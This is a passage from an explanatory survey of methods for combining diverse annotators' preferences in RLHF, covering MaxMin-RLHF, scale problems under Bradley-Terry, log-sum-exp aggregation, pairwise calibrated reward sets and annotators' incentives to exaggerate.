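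*MPO* (2025) shows that optimising for the worst-off group is equivalent to optimising a weighted average across groups, with the weights chosen to make the highest achievable average as low as possible. In the table, those weights are 50/50 regardless of group size. With the other zero point, the minority gets all the weight.

### The scale problem

The usual theoretical case for a weighted average is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. In the version given in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), each person has consistent preferences between gambles, which a utility function can represent. If society's preferences are also consistent, treat people symmetrically, and are indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then society must rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a version that requires only that society respect unanimous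 preferences, and leads to a weighted sum. But multiplying one person's utilities by ten leaves that person's preferences unchanged, so the theorem does not determine how to put different people's utilities on a common scale.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator's answers determine only the product of their true weight and their consistency $\beta$, because increasing either makes their choices more predictable. We therefore can't tell from a larger learned weight whether the annotator cares more or just answers more consistently. Repeating the questions doesn't help, since the new answers depend on the same product.

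Suppose two equally large groups have fitted weights of $+3$ and $-1$. If the second group cares as much as the first but answers a third as consistently, its true weight is $-3$ and the true average is zero. The average of the fitted weights is $+1$, which raises the average level of detail from 1 to about 1.6 in the three-response example. The second group would have to make up three quarters of the population for the fitted weights to average zero. But if its members are as consistent as the first group and care a third as much, they would give the same answers as in the previous case, and $+1$ would be the correct average.

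The problem is worse when a learner infers rewards from behaviour it assumes is optimal. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) points out that doubling a person's reward function leaves that person's best policy unchanged, so behaviour cannot reveal the scale. But the doubling can change which policy maximises the sum of people's rewards. The paper therefore strongly favours rules that don't depend on scale.

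A simple correction is to rescale every component so that the difference in reward between its best and worst responses is the same. This restores the tie between $+3$ and $-1$, but it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. A component with a weight of $+0.1$, from people who hardly care about detail, would then count as much as one with a weight of $-3$.

Nash's bargaining rule doesn't require a choice of scale for each person's rewards. It maximises the product of people's gains over their worst possible outcomes. Tripling one person's rewards triples this product for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Without a penalty, the rule gives an average level of 1 for the two equal groups, whether the second group's weight is $-1$ or $-3$, and 1.4 for the 70/30 population. The rule therefore gives no extra influence to people who really do care more.

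Rules that use only people's rankings also avoid the scale problem, but they are limited by Arrow's theorem, which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) reviews. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order each pair using only people's preferences about that pair. He proved that any such rule must always follow one particular person. Borda count avoids this result because it doesn't meet the last condition.

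Developers can sometimes use a shared preference to set the missing scale, but they need information beyond the comparisons to assume that it is shared. If they assume that both groups care equally about accuracy, and the second group's fitted weight on accuracy is also a third of the first group's, then lower consistency is the more likely explanation.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the worst-off rule to language models. Their version of EM assigns each annotator only to the reward function that best fits that annotator's answers. Each step of policy training finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and uses PPO to raise that group's reward.

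The first test of MaxMin-RLHF used GPT-2 on film reviews. In the training data, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Optimising a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because each group was nearly indifferent to what the other wanted, whereas in the running example no policy could satisfy both groups.

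The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 as the annotators. It covered three pairs of groups with different preferences. For one pair, a single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the groups were equal in size, 49% when the first group was twice as large, and 42% when it was ten times as large. GPT-4 then compared the trained language models with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives each model's win rate according to the first group's preferences and then the second's.

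| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for the second group in every row, and by more than ten points when the single reward was learned from 10:1 data. But its reward functions appear to have been learned from evenly mixed annotators, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The gains there range from about one to eight points, and the standard error of a single win rate with 50 prompts is about seven points, though it is mildly encouraging that the gains are all in the same direction.

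The experiment therefore does not show whether the method still works when the minority supplies few answers. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) argues that the method's reward estimates become inaccurate in this case. Such errors matter more under the worst-off rule than under an average, because the least accurate reward function may be the one that controls training. *SharedRep-RLHF* proposes learning traits that the groups share, so that the majority's answers also improve the minority's estimate.

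### Between the average and the minimum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give a formula that includes both rules as special cases. For $N$ people with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$ for a response, the combined reward is

$$\mathrm{Agg}_a = \frac{1}{a} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{a r_i}\right).$$

As $a$ approaches zero this becomes the average, and as $a$ falls towards $-\infty$ it becomes the minimum. For the 70/30 population, with the same zero point as before, the combined rewards are:

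| Value of a | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 | 1 |
| −1 | −2.6 | 0 | −1.8 | 1 |
| 0 | −1.2 | 0 | +1.2 | 2 |
| +1 | +1.8 | 0 | +2.6 | 2 |

The choice changes at $a \approx -0.28$, but this value depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling everyone's rewards has the same effect on the choice as doubling $a$. The formula combines rewards separately for each response, whereas MaxMin-RLHF uses each group's average over all responses. Without a penalty, MaxMin-RLHF would accept a policy that alternates between levels 0 and 2, since both groups then average zero. The minimum in this formula ranks level 1 above both of those responses.

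Intermediate values of $a$ address the objection that very small groups can dictate the outcome of a worst-case rule. With $a = -1$, the minority can prevent the most detailed response from being chosen only if it makes up at least 4.7% of the population. With $a = -2$, 0.25% is enough. A developer could also set a minimum component size to guard against giving control to a component made up of careless answers, but any such threshold also excludes some real minorities. Scoring responses by a low quantile of their predicted scores involves the same trade-off without explicit groups.

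Groups may also disagree about how to combine several objectives. *Projection Optimization* (2025) lets each group combine them in its own way and searches for a policy that comes as close as possible to every group's target.

Park and colleagues tested personal rewards on summaries of Reddit posts, using 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five annotators who had made the most. Models with a reward function for each person, or for each of two clusters, predicted choices better than a single reward, and the difference was statistically significant with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Personal rewards did less well when training changed only the last layer. The annotators were real people, unlike most users in personalisation research, but almost no chatbot user will make thousands of comparisons.

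The paper tested the aggregation formula by combining rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence. It reported only sample summaries for five values of $a$, and gives no evidence about which value people would prefer.

### Matching the annotators' split

The remaining option is to preserve the disagreement in a set of policies. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn $k$ reward functions with shares $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ from votes without annotator identifiers. They call the set $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

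$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(A) > r_j(B)\big] - p(A,B)\right)^{2}\right] \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $p(A,B)$ is the share of annotators who prefer A to B, and the average is over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting policy. Two functions with weights $+3$ and $-3$ and shares of 70% and 30% predict a 70/30 split on every pair. For pairs one unit apart the observed split is 68/32, so the squared error is only about 0.0004.

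A small set can be well calibrated for the same reason that a small poll can represent a large population. If we pick $k$ annotators at random and give their reward functions equal shares, the expected squared error on any pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five functions are therefore enough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, however many annotators there are. But the paper proves that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently), even for a single prompt with known vote shares. In practice, the researchers train one reward model at a time, fitting each new one to the error left by the earlier ones.

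A reward function in a calibrated set may not represent anyone's preferences, because anonymous votes can look the same whether two equal groups disagree or people have no preference. Halpern and colleagues accept this ambiguity and aim only to match the votes.

Squared error also stays small when a small group is left out. If 10% of annotators always prefer the shorter response and everyone else always prefers the longer one, a set of reward functions that omits the 10% predicts that 100% of annotators prefer the longer response instead of 90%, a squared error of 0.01. The paper proves that developers can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. The removal is meant to exclude extreme views, but in this example the minority's function disagrees with 90% of annotators and the majority's with 10%, so many thresholds for "extreme"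 would exclude the minority.

The experiments used four datasets (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries), with eight reward models trained on each. Sets of two to four models often had a lower calibration error than any single function that must predict a unanimous vote on every pair. This baseline is weak, because its error on a 70/30 split is at least 0.09, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can predict the split directly. The results show that several rankings describe the votes better than one ranking does, but not that they predict votes better than an ordinary reward model's probabilities.

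The paper describes three ways to use the resulting policies. A system can show the user several policies' answers, either separately or merged into one; select the policy that fits the user; or pick a policy at random, in proportion to its group's share of the population. Random selection preserves variety, which may be valuable in fiction or image generation, but it serves individuals poorly. In the 70/30 population, users would get an answer from their own group's policy 58% of the time on average ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), compared with 70% if everyone got the majority's. Selecting the right policy for each user would raise this to 100%, but the system would have to infer the user's group.

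### Incentives to misreport

Annotators who know how a developer will combine their answers may gain by exaggerating. Under the weighted average, the 30% minority could cancel the majority's influence if its fitted weight were $-7$ instead of $-3$, because $0.3 \times 7 = 0.7 \times 3$. To produce that weight, its members would only have to choose the shorter response 99.9% of the time, instead of 95%, when two responses differ by one unit of length. Because of the scale problem, the developer couldn't distinguish them from honest annotators who are very careful or have very strong preferences.

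Park and colleagues give an example for the minimum rule, in which annotators report probabilities instead of choices. One annotator gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, while all the others give A 20% and B 80%. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, here 20% for A and 40% for B, and rescales them to 33% and 67%. If the first annotator exaggerates and reports 87% for A and 13% for B, the minimum for B falls to 13% and the combined probability of A rises to 60%. This matches the first annotator's true preference, however many other annotators there are.

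Park and colleagues propose charging each annotator for the loss that their report causes the others, as in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction. Each annotator then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. The proof assumes that annotators care only about the payment and how close the combined opinion is to their own. Park and colleagues suggest that governments could impose such charges through taxes, or that companies could adjust what they pay annotators.

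Exaggeration may be a modest threat at present, since most annotators are paid by the task and have little reason to care how the model behaves. The threat would grow if companies invited the public to vote on the model's behaviour. Methods that match vote shares are harder to manipulate by exaggerating. If the minority chose the shorter response every time, the share of votes for the fuller one would fall only from 68.1% to 66.7%. With a separate policy for each person, exaggeration mainly distorts the answers that person receives.

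### When other people are affected

Separate policies avoid most of these problems when the only person affected is the user. They can't settle what a chatbot should do when a user wants a more convincing scam message, because the user's reward function leaves out the preferences of the people who will receive it. The same applies to requests for insults, defamation and dangerous instructions.

A developer can limit what users may personalise. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and deciding what role the annotators play in each. The level of detail in the chatbot's answers could then depend on the user's reward function, while the same rule for everyone determines which requests it refuses. On how to choose that rule, Coyne notes that many people think a majority decision gives even the losing side a reason to comply, particularly when there are many votes on different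 issues and everyone has a chance to win some.

Some preferences don't fall clearly on either side. A user who wants only arguments for their own political party is expressing a taste, but if millions do the same, it affects public debate for everyone. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward functions small partly to avoid such echo chambers. They also think matching the population's split may be the wrong goal on highly contested questions, where a neutral answer is often safer, although a seemingly neutral answer can still favour one side in how it frames the question.
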